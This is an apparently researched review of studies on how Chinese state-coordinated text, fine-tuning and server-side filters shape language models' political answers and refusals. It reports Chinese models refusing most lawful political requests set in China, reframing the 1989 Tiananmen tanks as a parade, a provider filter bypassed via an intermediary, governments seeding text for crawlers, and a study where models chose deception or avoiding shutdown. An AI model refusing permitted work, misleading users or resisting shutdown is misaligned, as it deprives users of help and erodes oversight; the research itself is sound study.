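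Waight and colleagues point out that the overall rate is about 41 times the share of pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. But that compares copied text with web addresses, and other sites copy Wikipedia too. In a fairer comparison, the researchers searched for text that matched Wikipedia articles and found that state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common.

Only 12 percent of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. The top site, a news site owned by the Party's Beijing committee, supplied only 4,059 of the 3.1 million matches. A developer who blocked every known Chinese government and news site would therefore keep most of the official wording.

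A match does not show why a page contains official wording. An article that quotes a long government statement to criticise it would match too. CulturaX may also differ from the private corpora used to train commercial chatbots.

### Phrases that commercial models remember

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models could complete official phrases from memory. They used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated documents, and another 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one required changes to fewer than 40 percent of the characters.

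Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. About half of these completions also passed a stricter limit of 20 percent. The researchers chose phrases that models were especially likely to have memorised, so these rates don't measure how much of any corpus is official text.

A model might also finish a slogan correctly because the slogan has few possible endings. To check this, the researchers looked at how each phrase's opening words continued in a sample of about 9.5 million web pages. The official phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. Their openings were also rarer, with a median of 89 appearances, compared with 3,469 for the ordinary phrases. The published examples of ordinary phrases are all legal boilerplate, such as notices that an article represents only its author's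 views.

A harder test used three random sentences from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Together, the models completed 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus perfectly reproduced the ending of one, a call for legal officials to be loyal to the Party, the state, the people and the law. Several other completions are weaker evidence because they are condolence messages from Xi, which follow such a fixed form that a model could probably finish one it had never seen.

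The close copies make it very likely that these American models trained on some state-coordinated text. They do not show how much, or whether that text changed the opinions expressed in the models' output.

### Extra training on scripted news

To test cause and effect, the researchers gave extra pretraining to Meta's Llama 2 13B, a version with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese text. They trained three versions, each on a different Chinese corpus:

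- scripted newspaper articles
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages of similar length from CulturaX, leaving out any that resembled state-coordinated text

The unscripted articles separate the effect of the scripts from the effect of training on Chinese news in general. The state also controls the newspapers that published them, so they do not represent a free press.

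The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same set of mostly English questions and answers, so that it could hold a conversation. They asked each copy 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a Llama 2 model that had received only the fine-tuning.

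After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the model gave the answer more favourable to China almost 80 percent of the time when the question was in Chinese. A rate of 50 percent would have meant no change. Training on the other two corpora also made answers more favourable to China, but by less. With 144 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 80 percent is about 6.5 percentage points. The 6,400 examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens, while ordinary pretraining uses trillions.

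The 80 percent figure counts how often the answers moved, not how far. Individual answers give some idea of the distance. After 64,000 examples, the models answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" as follows:

| Extra training | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
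| Scripted news | No, a democracy that fully reflects the people |

The models' answers did not fall into such a clear order on every question. When asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the model trained on ordinary web pages answered yes and wrongly described a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted news also answered yes, but added that candidates needed government approval.

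The scripted articles had their largest effect on answers in Chinese. They also affected answers in Japanese and, less strongly, Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. English answers changed a little. Repeating the test with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model from the same family, led to the same conclusions.

This experiment is the best evidence that state-coordinated text can change a model's answers, but it probably overstates the effect in a commercial model. The researchers added the scripted articles at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material best. In a commercial corpus, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. The effect also shrank when the researchers translated the fine-tuning examples into Chinese, so companies' multilingual fine-tuning might weaken it further. A closer test would be to train two large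 models from scratch, one with the official text and one without, but that would be extremely expensive.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If state-coordinated text affects commercial models in the same way, these models should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues preregistered a test of this. In both languages, they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions, such as whether Xi Jinping is a good leader or whether the national legislature represents the people. They then translated each pair of answers into a single language so that the nine human raters could not tell which had originally been in Chinese.

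For questions about China, the raters chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. The second figure is an average across countries, and the Chinese answers were often more favourable to some of them and less favourable to others.

The researchers repeated the test on four models and used language models to judge the answers. Claude 3 Opus judged both Claude models and GPT-4o judged both GPT models, so each judge also rated its own answers. A check against human ratings suggested that the judges' errors had little effect on the results.

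| Model | Chinese answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8 percent |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 percent |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 percent |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2 percent |

Each company's larger model showed the bigger gap. Several models also gave more favorable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not about Britain or the United States.

Real users' questions gave similar results. The researchers took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who shared their chat logs in exchange for free access. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. By their estimate, only 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concerned Chinese politics, and nearly half of those were requests to write something, often a school essay or work document.

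These comparisons measure the gap between two answers but cannot show which is closer to the truth. Unusually harsh English-language coverage of China could produce the same gap, as could more thorough fine-tuning in English. Chinese writers might also praise their country without prompting from the state, as people do elsewhere.

The gap in American models is also much smaller than the difference between an American model and a Chinese one. GPT-4o, again acting as the judge, rated DeepSeek-R1's answer as more favourable to China than its own for 99 percent of the prompts. DeepSeek works under Chinese content rules and may have shaped those answers during fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of its pretraining data.

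### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study helps answer the objection that national pride explains the results. If the only cause were that people write kindly about their own country, models should praise Norway in Norwegian as readily as they praise Vietnam in Vietnamese.

The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language, which gives their governments an unusually large influence over what appears in that language. They asked the models about each country, its institutions and its leaders in both English and the national language, using about 134 questions per country. They compared each country's results with its score on the World Press Freedom Index, compiled by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

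In countries where the press was less free, models tended to give more favourable answers in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, national-language answers were about as favourable as English ones or somewhat less so, so national pride alone does not explain the pattern.

The pattern broadly held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, and with other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead of the language's home country. This makes it unlikely that models are just more polite in certain languages. The pattern was weaker for questions about leaders, particularly in the Claude models, which avoided judging political figures.

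The result is still a correlation across 37 countries, which differ in much besides press freedom. Wealth, the amount of text online and how well a model handles the language could all contribute to it. The language rule is also imperfect. South Africa qualifies because most Afrikaans speakers live there, but most South Africans have a different first language.

A smaller study of vaccine recommendations suggests that official text can affect models' answers even without state control of the press. The researchers asked models in 56 languages when children should receive particular doses. Regardless of language, the most common answer was the American schedule. Where a country's recommendation differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own recommendation about 8 percent of the time if 60 percent of the language's speakers lived there, and about 17 percent of the time if 98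 percent did. Health ministries repeat the same advice in the same words, and in some languages few other institutions publish as much on the subject.

### Newer models and remaining doubts

GPT-4o, from 2024, is the newest American model in the main published figures. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation, paired-language and cross-country results with the newest models available at publication. Their companion website presents this work alongside interactive versions of the original studies. The replication did not include the extra-training experiment.

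Future results may be hard to interpret. A company could remove the language gap by translating every question into English before the model answers, or by fine-tuning the model to answer consistently across languages. The paired test would then show no difference, although official text could still be affecting the answers in every language.

One of the journal's referees objected that the main finding in an early version of the paper was unsurprising, since models are known to absorb the biases of their training data. The objection is fair for the language gap alone, but the paper's more useful contribution is to combine a count in a real corpus with an experiment that changed only the training text. There is still no estimate of how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from state-coordinated text and how much from other Chinese text.

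### Free state media and closed newspapers

State-owned outlets often make their articles free to read because they do not depend on subscriptions. Many independent newspapers charge readers, block AI crawlers or sue AI companies. Waight and colleagues argue that official text therefore has an advantage in any corpus developers collect from the open web.

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this point. Its dataset, released in October 2026, contains 118 million articles from state and public media in 114 languages, or about 58 million without duplicates. The articles come from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora also made from Common Crawl. The researchers used an existing database to label each outlet as either government-controlled or, like the BBC, editorially independent of the government.

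In the English corpus, controlled outlets' share of these articles rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, but their share of all English pages does not indicate a large influx of propaganda. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the first two.

| | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State and public media, share of all English pages | 0.36 percent | 0.19 percent |
| Controlled outlets, share of those pages | 39 percent | 93 percent |
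| Controlled outlets, share of all English pages | 0.14 percent | 0.18 percent |
| Independent public outlets, share of all English pages | 0.22 percent | 0.01 percent |

State-controlled outlets had only a slightly larger share of the corpus in 2025 than in 2013, while independent public broadcasters had almost vanished from it. Most of that decline came in 2024. Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out of web crawlers. They infer this from page counts, so other changes in the crawl may have contributed, though the timing fits the spread of restrictions on AI crawlers since 2023.

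The results also depend on which outlets are labeled "controlled." Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and in 2025 the database reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2025 labels, the United States has about 9.2 million controlled pages in the English corpus, more than Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rises from 33 to 82 percent, a slightly smaller increase than with the 2025 labels.

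The dataset includes private outlets only if a government has captured them, so it cannot be used to measure what share of all news comes from governments. It also misses official text that appears on other people's websites. Pages at state media web addresses make up only 0.2 percent of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, whereas Waight and colleagues found official wording in 1.64 percent of the Chinese pages in CulturaX. The corpora and definitions differ, but much of the gap is probably due to other sites copying official text.

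Less widely used languages are more exposed to state and public media. Such outlets supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages. They include American outlets now labelled controlled, such as Radio Free Asia, which publishes in Uyghur.

State media can also reach users without being in the training data, if a chatbot looks up articles while answering. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about disputed territories, such as Crimea, which Russian outlets say "rejoined" Russia and Ukrainian outlets say was annexed. They gave four models state media articles and measured how often the English answers agreed with Wikipedia about who controls each territory. Agreement fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and source, rose in two and stayed about the same in six. A model's answers differed most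 between languages when the articles were in English, which governments write for foreign readers. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, so newer ones may handle conflicting sources better.

### Influence on models a state does not regulate

Waight and colleagues think that official text has so far influenced foreign models unintentionally, because the propaganda was written for human readers. They worry that governments will now deliberately write text for crawlers to collect. This would work best if the same phrases were repeated across many sites, in a language that has little text online and is spoken mostly in one country.

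In China, screening training data can increase state-controlled media's effect on what models say. A developer that follows the national standard must remove text that incites subversion or harms the national image, but has no reason to remove scripted news. Official content therefore makes up a larger share of what remains, as it does when censors delete articles from the web.

A foreign developer that wanted less official text in its corpus would have to search for the wording itself, because filtering out a list of government websites would miss most of it. It could compare its corpus with known scripts, as the researchers did, and limit how often the same passage appears. Deleting every match would be a mistake because official articles also contain ordinary facts. For example, one passage that the models had memorised reports a cut in Chinese interest rates. A developer could also license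 independent reporting in the languages where official text is most common, although licensing deals often leave out publishers in those languages.

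## Separating the effects of training data from later censorship

If a Chinese chatbot gives no useful answer when asked what happened in Beijing in June 1989, the model may have seen little about the subject in pretraining, because censors deleted the pages or the developer screened them out. It may instead have learned in fine-tuning to decline such questions, or it may have written a full answer that a filter on the company's servers then blocked. The user can't easily tell these causes apart, but the difference matters to anyone who downloads the model, because the download retains the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning but doesn't include the server filter.

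The way a model fails to answer is a first clue to whether the cause is training data or later censorship. Gaps in the training data tend to produce vague or wrong answers, because a model that lacks information often guesses. A polished apology or a stock official statement is more likely to come from fine-tuning, and an error code is more likely to come from a filter. Comparisons that change one thing at a time provide better evidence.

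| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service and downloaded weights | A filter on the company's servers | Whether both run the same version of the model |
| Base model (pretraining only) and fine-tuned version | Fine-tuning | Whether the base model already had a weaker form of the behaviour |
| Chinese and English prompts | Different text, or different fine-tuning, in each language | Which of the two |
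| China and a foreign or fictional setting | Special treatment of China | Whether it comes from law, general caution or the corpus |

### Filters around the service

Filters are the easiest to detect, because they often react to text that has little to do with the question. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models with questions about companies' annual reports, on topics such as revenue and cash flow. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. The service returned the error "Content Exists Risk". Another Chinese model, GLM 5, refused a question about the American clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose filing mentions business disruption from protests in Hong Kong.

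Kimi K2.6 provided the clearest comparison. Its developer's own API rejected 20 questions as "high risk", but the model answered all of them when Spörer sent identical requests through an intermediary, so the weights did not cause those refusals. Three other Chinese models refused nothing, but Spörer reached them only through intermediaries, and their developers' own services might have filtered the questions.

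Filters can also be inconsistent. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), the service for Kimi K3 rejected seven of eight games that each used 1,024 encyclopedia entries. A tester who asks only once could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

Someone who sees only a model's test score can mistake the effect of a filter for a gap in the training data. *SeekerGym* (2026), a test of how well models find information, gave the Chinese model Qwen3-235B a low score on Chinese history, mainly because Alibaba Cloud's filter blocked the Wikipedia articles on the former leaders Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng every time.

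### Censorship inside the weights

If a model still censors its answers when people run it on their own computers, the company's filter can't be the cause. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek-R1 does this. They collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o and dropped any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful. They kept about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored.

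R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it skipped that step. It gave a stock positive statement about China in 97.3 percent of cases and refused in the other 2.7 percent. The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored, so these figures do not show how often R1 censors political questions in general. But missing pretraining text is unlikely to make a model skip its reasoning and recite a statement, so fine-tuning is the likelier source.

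Researchers can also look for the behaviour in a model's internal activity. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a recurring pattern of activity, in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. It also describes a test of how the feature affects answers to 30 neutrally worded questions about subjects such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang. Such a feature is part of the model itself, not a separate filter. But finding it doesn't show whether it came from pretraining or fine-tuning, because both adjust the same parameters.

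### Base models and fine-tuned models

The obvious way to tell when the behaviour arose is to question the base model, before any fine-tuning, but base models are made to continue text and are poor at answering questions. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models and five base models. The base models' answers were too incoherent to support a firm comparison.

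Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, avoided this problem by comparing the models' internal activity instead of their answers. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the fine-tuned version's activity on ordinary prompts. After this training, the two should differ mainly where the fine-tuned model does something that ordinary prompts don't bring out. They then measured the mismatch on 518 groups of ten prompts, and it was largest for the group about sensitive Chinese politics. That group did not stand out when they repeated the procedure with a pair of Llama 2 models.

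Both versions of Qwen2.5 share the same pretraining, so the result points to fine-tuning. The evidence is limited. It concerns one small Chinese model, and Haselhorst and colleagues describe their signal for censorship as modest and do not treat it as proof of intent. Base models may also show some effects of fine-tuning, because synthetic text in the pretraining corpus could pass on another model's refusals.

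### Refusal rates on Chinese politics

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They based 145 questions on events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

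When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as would be expected if the training corpus caused the refusals, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups of models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions about subjects that China allows people to discuss, so the Chinese models were not simply less capable or more cautious in general. This second comparison is weaker evidence against the corpus explanation, though, because censors also delete text by topic.

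Between 8 and 22 percent of the Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A model trained on almost no text about Liu might well make that error. But missing data would not obviously explain why ChatGLM responded to other questions by apologising and saying it can provide only "objective information". The same models may have both gaps in their training data and trained refusals.

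ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, which hints that the law may have increased refusals. But ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which could explain the difference equally well, and one model is not enough to establish a trend.

Regulators have also pressed for changes to data and filters at the same time. According to Pan and Xu, the internet regulator reported after a 2025 campaign that Baichuan had dropped questionable data sources and tightened its crawling rules, while the company 360 had improved its software for blocking political content. Comparing models from before and after the campaign would therefore mix the effects of training data with those of filtering.

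### The same request in another country

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids many of the problems of comparing different models by changing a few words in a request to the same model. Its main test has 216 political requests, all for lawful and nonviolent activity. Each request comes in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and only the names of the cities and the government change.

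The study tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American models, and two small open-weight models, which it analysed separately. The table gives the share of English requests that the Chinese and American groups each refused.

| Setting | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1 percent | 22.9 percent |
| Foreign democracy | 24.0 percent | 0.0 percent |
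| Invented place | 28.5 percent | 0.3 percent |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked about Chinese cities, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The requests also varied in two other ways. Some asked for help with organising other people, such as for a protest or a boycott, and others for help with research or writing that one person could do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. The Chinese models refused these shares, averaged over the three settings:

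| | Working alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6 percent | 53.7 percent |
| Opposes the government | 41.7 percent | 65.7 percent |

Asking for help to organise others raised the refusal rate by 27.1 percentage points, while asking for help to oppose the government raised it by 15.0. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in *support* of a government. Part of the organising effect is not specific to politics, since organising also raised the refusal rate by 8 points for non-political activities such as a charity book drive. The rest resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors were harsher on posts that could bring people together than on criticism.

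The models also refused many requests for solitary criticism, but not because they misclassified it as organising. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Doubao refused some of the task, but the other three correctly labelled solitary criticism as non-mobilising 95.2 percent of the time.

A corpus full of official news could make a model praise the government, but it less easily explains why a model would help with a petition in Canada, refuse to help with the same petition in China, and refuse to help with a rally supporting the government. Fine-tuning and filters are more plausible causes, but this experiment can't separate the two because Liu and colleagues counted a block by the platform as a refusal.

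The American models had no Chinese regulator to satisfy, yet they too refused far more often when the setting was China. Perhaps they had learned, from their training corpora or in fine-tuning, that organising there is dangerous for the user. The gap in refusal rates between China and a foreign democracy is about 62 points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, so roughly 39 points are specific to the Chinese group, and even those may not all come from law.

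A broader comparison was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues checked whether Chinese models were stricter than American ones about political requests in particular, or about harmful requests of every kind. The extra strictness on politics was 18.4 points, but when they reassigned the labels "Chinese" and "American" in every possible way, about 24 percent of the assignments gave a result at least that large. With only eight models, the experiment that changes the wording is much more informative than the comparison by nationality.

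### From refusal to reframing

A model can also give a fluent but misleading answer. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied nine open-weight models that accept both images and text, seven of them Chinese. They ran 21,708 trials using 200 core images on politically sensitive topics, prompts in Chinese and English, and several variations. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject. One response described the column of tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade.

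Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals became less common and official framing more common.

| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6 percent | 33.0 percent |

Yang and colleagues think that changes in fine-tuning explain this pattern better than a stable corpus does. That is plausible, but Alibaba may also have changed its corpus between generations. The models also differ in size, and the last has a new architecture. The typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800, and a longer answer has more room for an official phrase. Four generations are also too few to establish a statistically reliable trend.

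The training corpus seems to have some effect. Official framing appeared in 18.7 percent of the Chinese models' answers in Chinese and 7.1 percent of their answers in English. For the two foreign models, one French and one American, the rates were 6.4 percent in Chinese and 1.6 percent in English. The developers of those two models do not work under Chinese content rules, so Chinese-language training text is a likely reason for the gap between languages, though Yang and colleagues caution that fine-tuning could also produce one.

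When the researchers named a subject in text without a picture, 36.5 percent of answers advanced the official account, compared with 9.8 percent when they showed a picture of the same subject. Models may have failed to recognise some of the pictures, which would have prevented them from reframing those subjects.

The exact percentages depend on which AI model is the judge. Chinese models advanced the official account about 3.2 times as often as foreign ones by Claude's count, but 1.6 times as often by GPT-5.5's. Three human experts often disagreed about what counted as official framing. Both AI judges missed more than half of the cases that a majority of the experts identified, so the true rates are probably higher.

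### A Chinese model with more bias in English

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government, did not evade the question and avoided Communist Party formulas such as "inalienable part" of China. A high score therefore means answers closer to Taiwan's position.

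| Model | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek Chat's result is hard to explain by training data alone. Beijing's position on Taiwan is much more common in Chinese text than in English, so a model that only reflected its corpus should do worse in Chinese. American models tend to show that pattern, both in the experiments on state-controlled media and in Ko's test, where GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored 8 in Chinese and 10 in English.

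However, Ko's Chinese prompts used only Traditional characters, which people write in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not in mainland China. The prompts may have steered DeepSeek towards Taiwanese text, which would raise its Chinese score without any difference in fine-tuning. That could explain its score of 5 in Chinese but not its score of 1 in English. Most English writing does not call Taiwan an inalienable part of China, and the ten American models scored between 6 and 10 in English. Something other than ordinary English web text therefore probably lowered DeepSeek's English score, and it could have been fine-tuning or a filter.

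Ko suggests that the developer may have deliberately tuned the model to spread official views abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative. MiniMax's scores show the opposite pattern, and the French model Mistral Large 3 scored only 3 in English, so a model can score low without Chinese control.

The sample is also tiny. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and passed none in English that it failed in Chinese. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046, but the test is an approximation that works poorly with so few questions. If each of the four had been equally likely to go either way, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight (2 × (1/2)⁴). The difference could easily be chance, especially because DeepSeek Chat was the most extreme of 17 models.

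Liu and colleagues' larger experiment supports the general point better. When they repeated it in Chinese, the effect of organising others was almost unchanged, at 29.2 points, but the gap between China and foreign settings was about 42 points smaller than in English. Deflections, such as heavily qualified advice, had replaced some of the refusals. They made up 23 percent of the political answers in Chinese and 2 percent in English. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English, whereas an explanation based on the training corpus would predict the largest gap in Chinese.

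### What the label "Chinese model" combines

Any comparison between Chinese and foreign models is open to the objection that the two groups differ in training data, engineers, customers and commercial aims, as well as in the laws they work under. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and found a divide between Chinese models aimed at international users and those aimed at domestic users. An average for "Chinese models" therefore depends on which ones a researcher picks.

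Experiments that change only the wording of a request partly answer the objection. They show that a model treats China differently, whatever its general habits, but not why its developer built it that way. Liu and colleagues still have three possible explanations for why models refuse such a wide range of requests: companies make them overly cautious because the rules are vague and mistakes can have serious consequences, ordinary safety training also makes them refuse political requests, or the training data itself contributes to the refusals.

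The effects of law and data are also hard to separate in principle, because the national standard covers both the training corpus and the finished model's refusals, so it can change a model's behaviour at either stage. The most useful evidence would come from models that share one stage but differ in the other. For example, a company could fine-tune the same base model once for mainland users and once for export, and let researchers compare the two. Outsiders can already make a rough version of this comparison when a foreign company fine-tunes a Chinese base model, although the foreign company will have changed other things too.

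### Open-weight models abroad

A foreign company that uses a Chinese model through the developer's API may also get the filter. The filter could block an answer about Ralph Lauren for an analyst in Zurich because of one line about Hong Kong. Downloading the weights would avoid the filter, but not any censorship the model learned in training.

Yang and colleagues estimate that the model families they tested have hundreds of millions of downloads in total, with far more for the Chinese families than for the foreign ones. The models in the study are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Download counts don't measure the number of users, but developers adapt these models and build them into other products, whose customers may never learn where the model came from. The behaviour can also spread without the original weights, since DeepSeek-R1's censorship carries over to models distilled from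 it, according to Ko's summary of the research.

Liu and colleagues say this risk depends on how much of the refusal behaviour is in the weights, which their experiment did not measure. The two open-weight models they tested, one American and one Chinese, together refused 36.8 percent of requests set in China and 22.2 percent of those set elsewhere, a much smaller gap than the hosted Chinese models had.

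People who download a model can change its behaviour. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that independent groups have altered DeepSeek-R1's behaviour without retraining it from scratch, and Rozado found that a modest amount of fine-tuning data can move a model's political position. But a company that trains a model to stop refusing may still get fluent answers that repeat the official position. A simple search for refusal phrases would miss most of these answers. In the vision-language study, it found 73 percent of explicit refusals but only 4.6 percent of the reframed answers. The company would have to read the answers and check them against the facts in every language its customers use.

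## Judging the effect on a model's values

A chatbot that never discusses Chinese politics still gives advice about marriage, money and quarrels with parents, and that advice favours some values over others. Some Chinese researchers and officials want it to favour Chinese values and are building training data for this purpose. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) mentions a "mainstream values corpus" from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

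### Whose values?

Value alignment means making an AI system act in line with human values, but *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes researchers for rarely defining "values". In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues use the psychologist Milton Rokeach's definition of values as standards that guide action and show most clearly when challenged. They measure a model's values by giving it situations in which two values support different actions and recording which action it chooses.

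That leaves open whose values the model should follow. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats alignment as a relation between the AI, its user, its developer and society. For official corpora, society has to be split into the public and the state, because the two can want different things. Suppose a worker whose employer owes her three months' wages asks a chatbot whether to complain online.

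| Aligned with | The chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| The user | Helps her get paid, and helps with the post if she wants it |
| The population | Matches what most people in her country would think right |
| The developer | Protects the company from complaints, or keeps her chatting |
| The state | Sends her to official mediation and discourages publicity |

An explanation of how to file a wage claim might satisfy all four, but they would probably disagree if she asked for help getting 200 co-workers to post on the same day. Chinese models often refuse such requests.

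### The argument for an official corpus

The fear that English text will give Chinese models Western values, which Li, Feng and Huang expressed, belongs to a longer argument:

- Models absorb values from their training data.
- The data available now lean towards other societies, above all the United States.
- A state may correct that lean for its own public.
- A carefully chosen corpus will correct it.

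There is good evidence that models absorb values from data, though the best of it concerns how AI systems should behave, not national culture. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of which was something like deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

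| Text about AI in the corpus | Chose the harmful option | Same, on subjects the added text did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 percent | 22 percent |
| Added text about AI behaving badly | 51 percent | 40 percent |
| Added text about AI behaving well | 9 percent | 6 percent |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, even though the added text made up only about 1 percent of the corpus. If political values work the same way, an official corpus could change a model more than China's screening rules do, since those rules only remove material.

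A large difference remained even after Tice and colleagues gave the four models identical fine-tuning, which comes later in training and might have overridden these effects. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one whose training data included text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text.

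### Do existing models lean towards America?

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires about moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. Both groups of models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, the lean toward American answers was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly.

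Other studies have found answers closer to Chinese culture. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek gave less weight to power and achievement than ChatGPT and Gemini did, as one might expect of a model from a more collectivist culture. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen closely matched standard measures of Chinese culture, but that DeepSeek scored low on acceptance of hierarchy, much like the United States. The lean towards American values is probably real, but its size depends heavily on the questionnaire.

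The cause of this lean is also uncertain. All these studies compared finished models, so it could come from fine-tuning, especially if Chinese developers trained on American chatbots' answers. If so, adding Chinese web text might do little to remove it. A defender of official corpora can reply that fine-tuning examples are data too, and that the state could supply those instead.

### May a state correct the lean?

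In the most careful defence of national values, the Danish paper *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that a country which does not write down values for its own models will get those of foreign companies. They want citizens to help draft the document and keep revising it. It would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and would include the minority's version of any contested provision, with the same standing as the majority's. The record would also show whether the same group kept losing.

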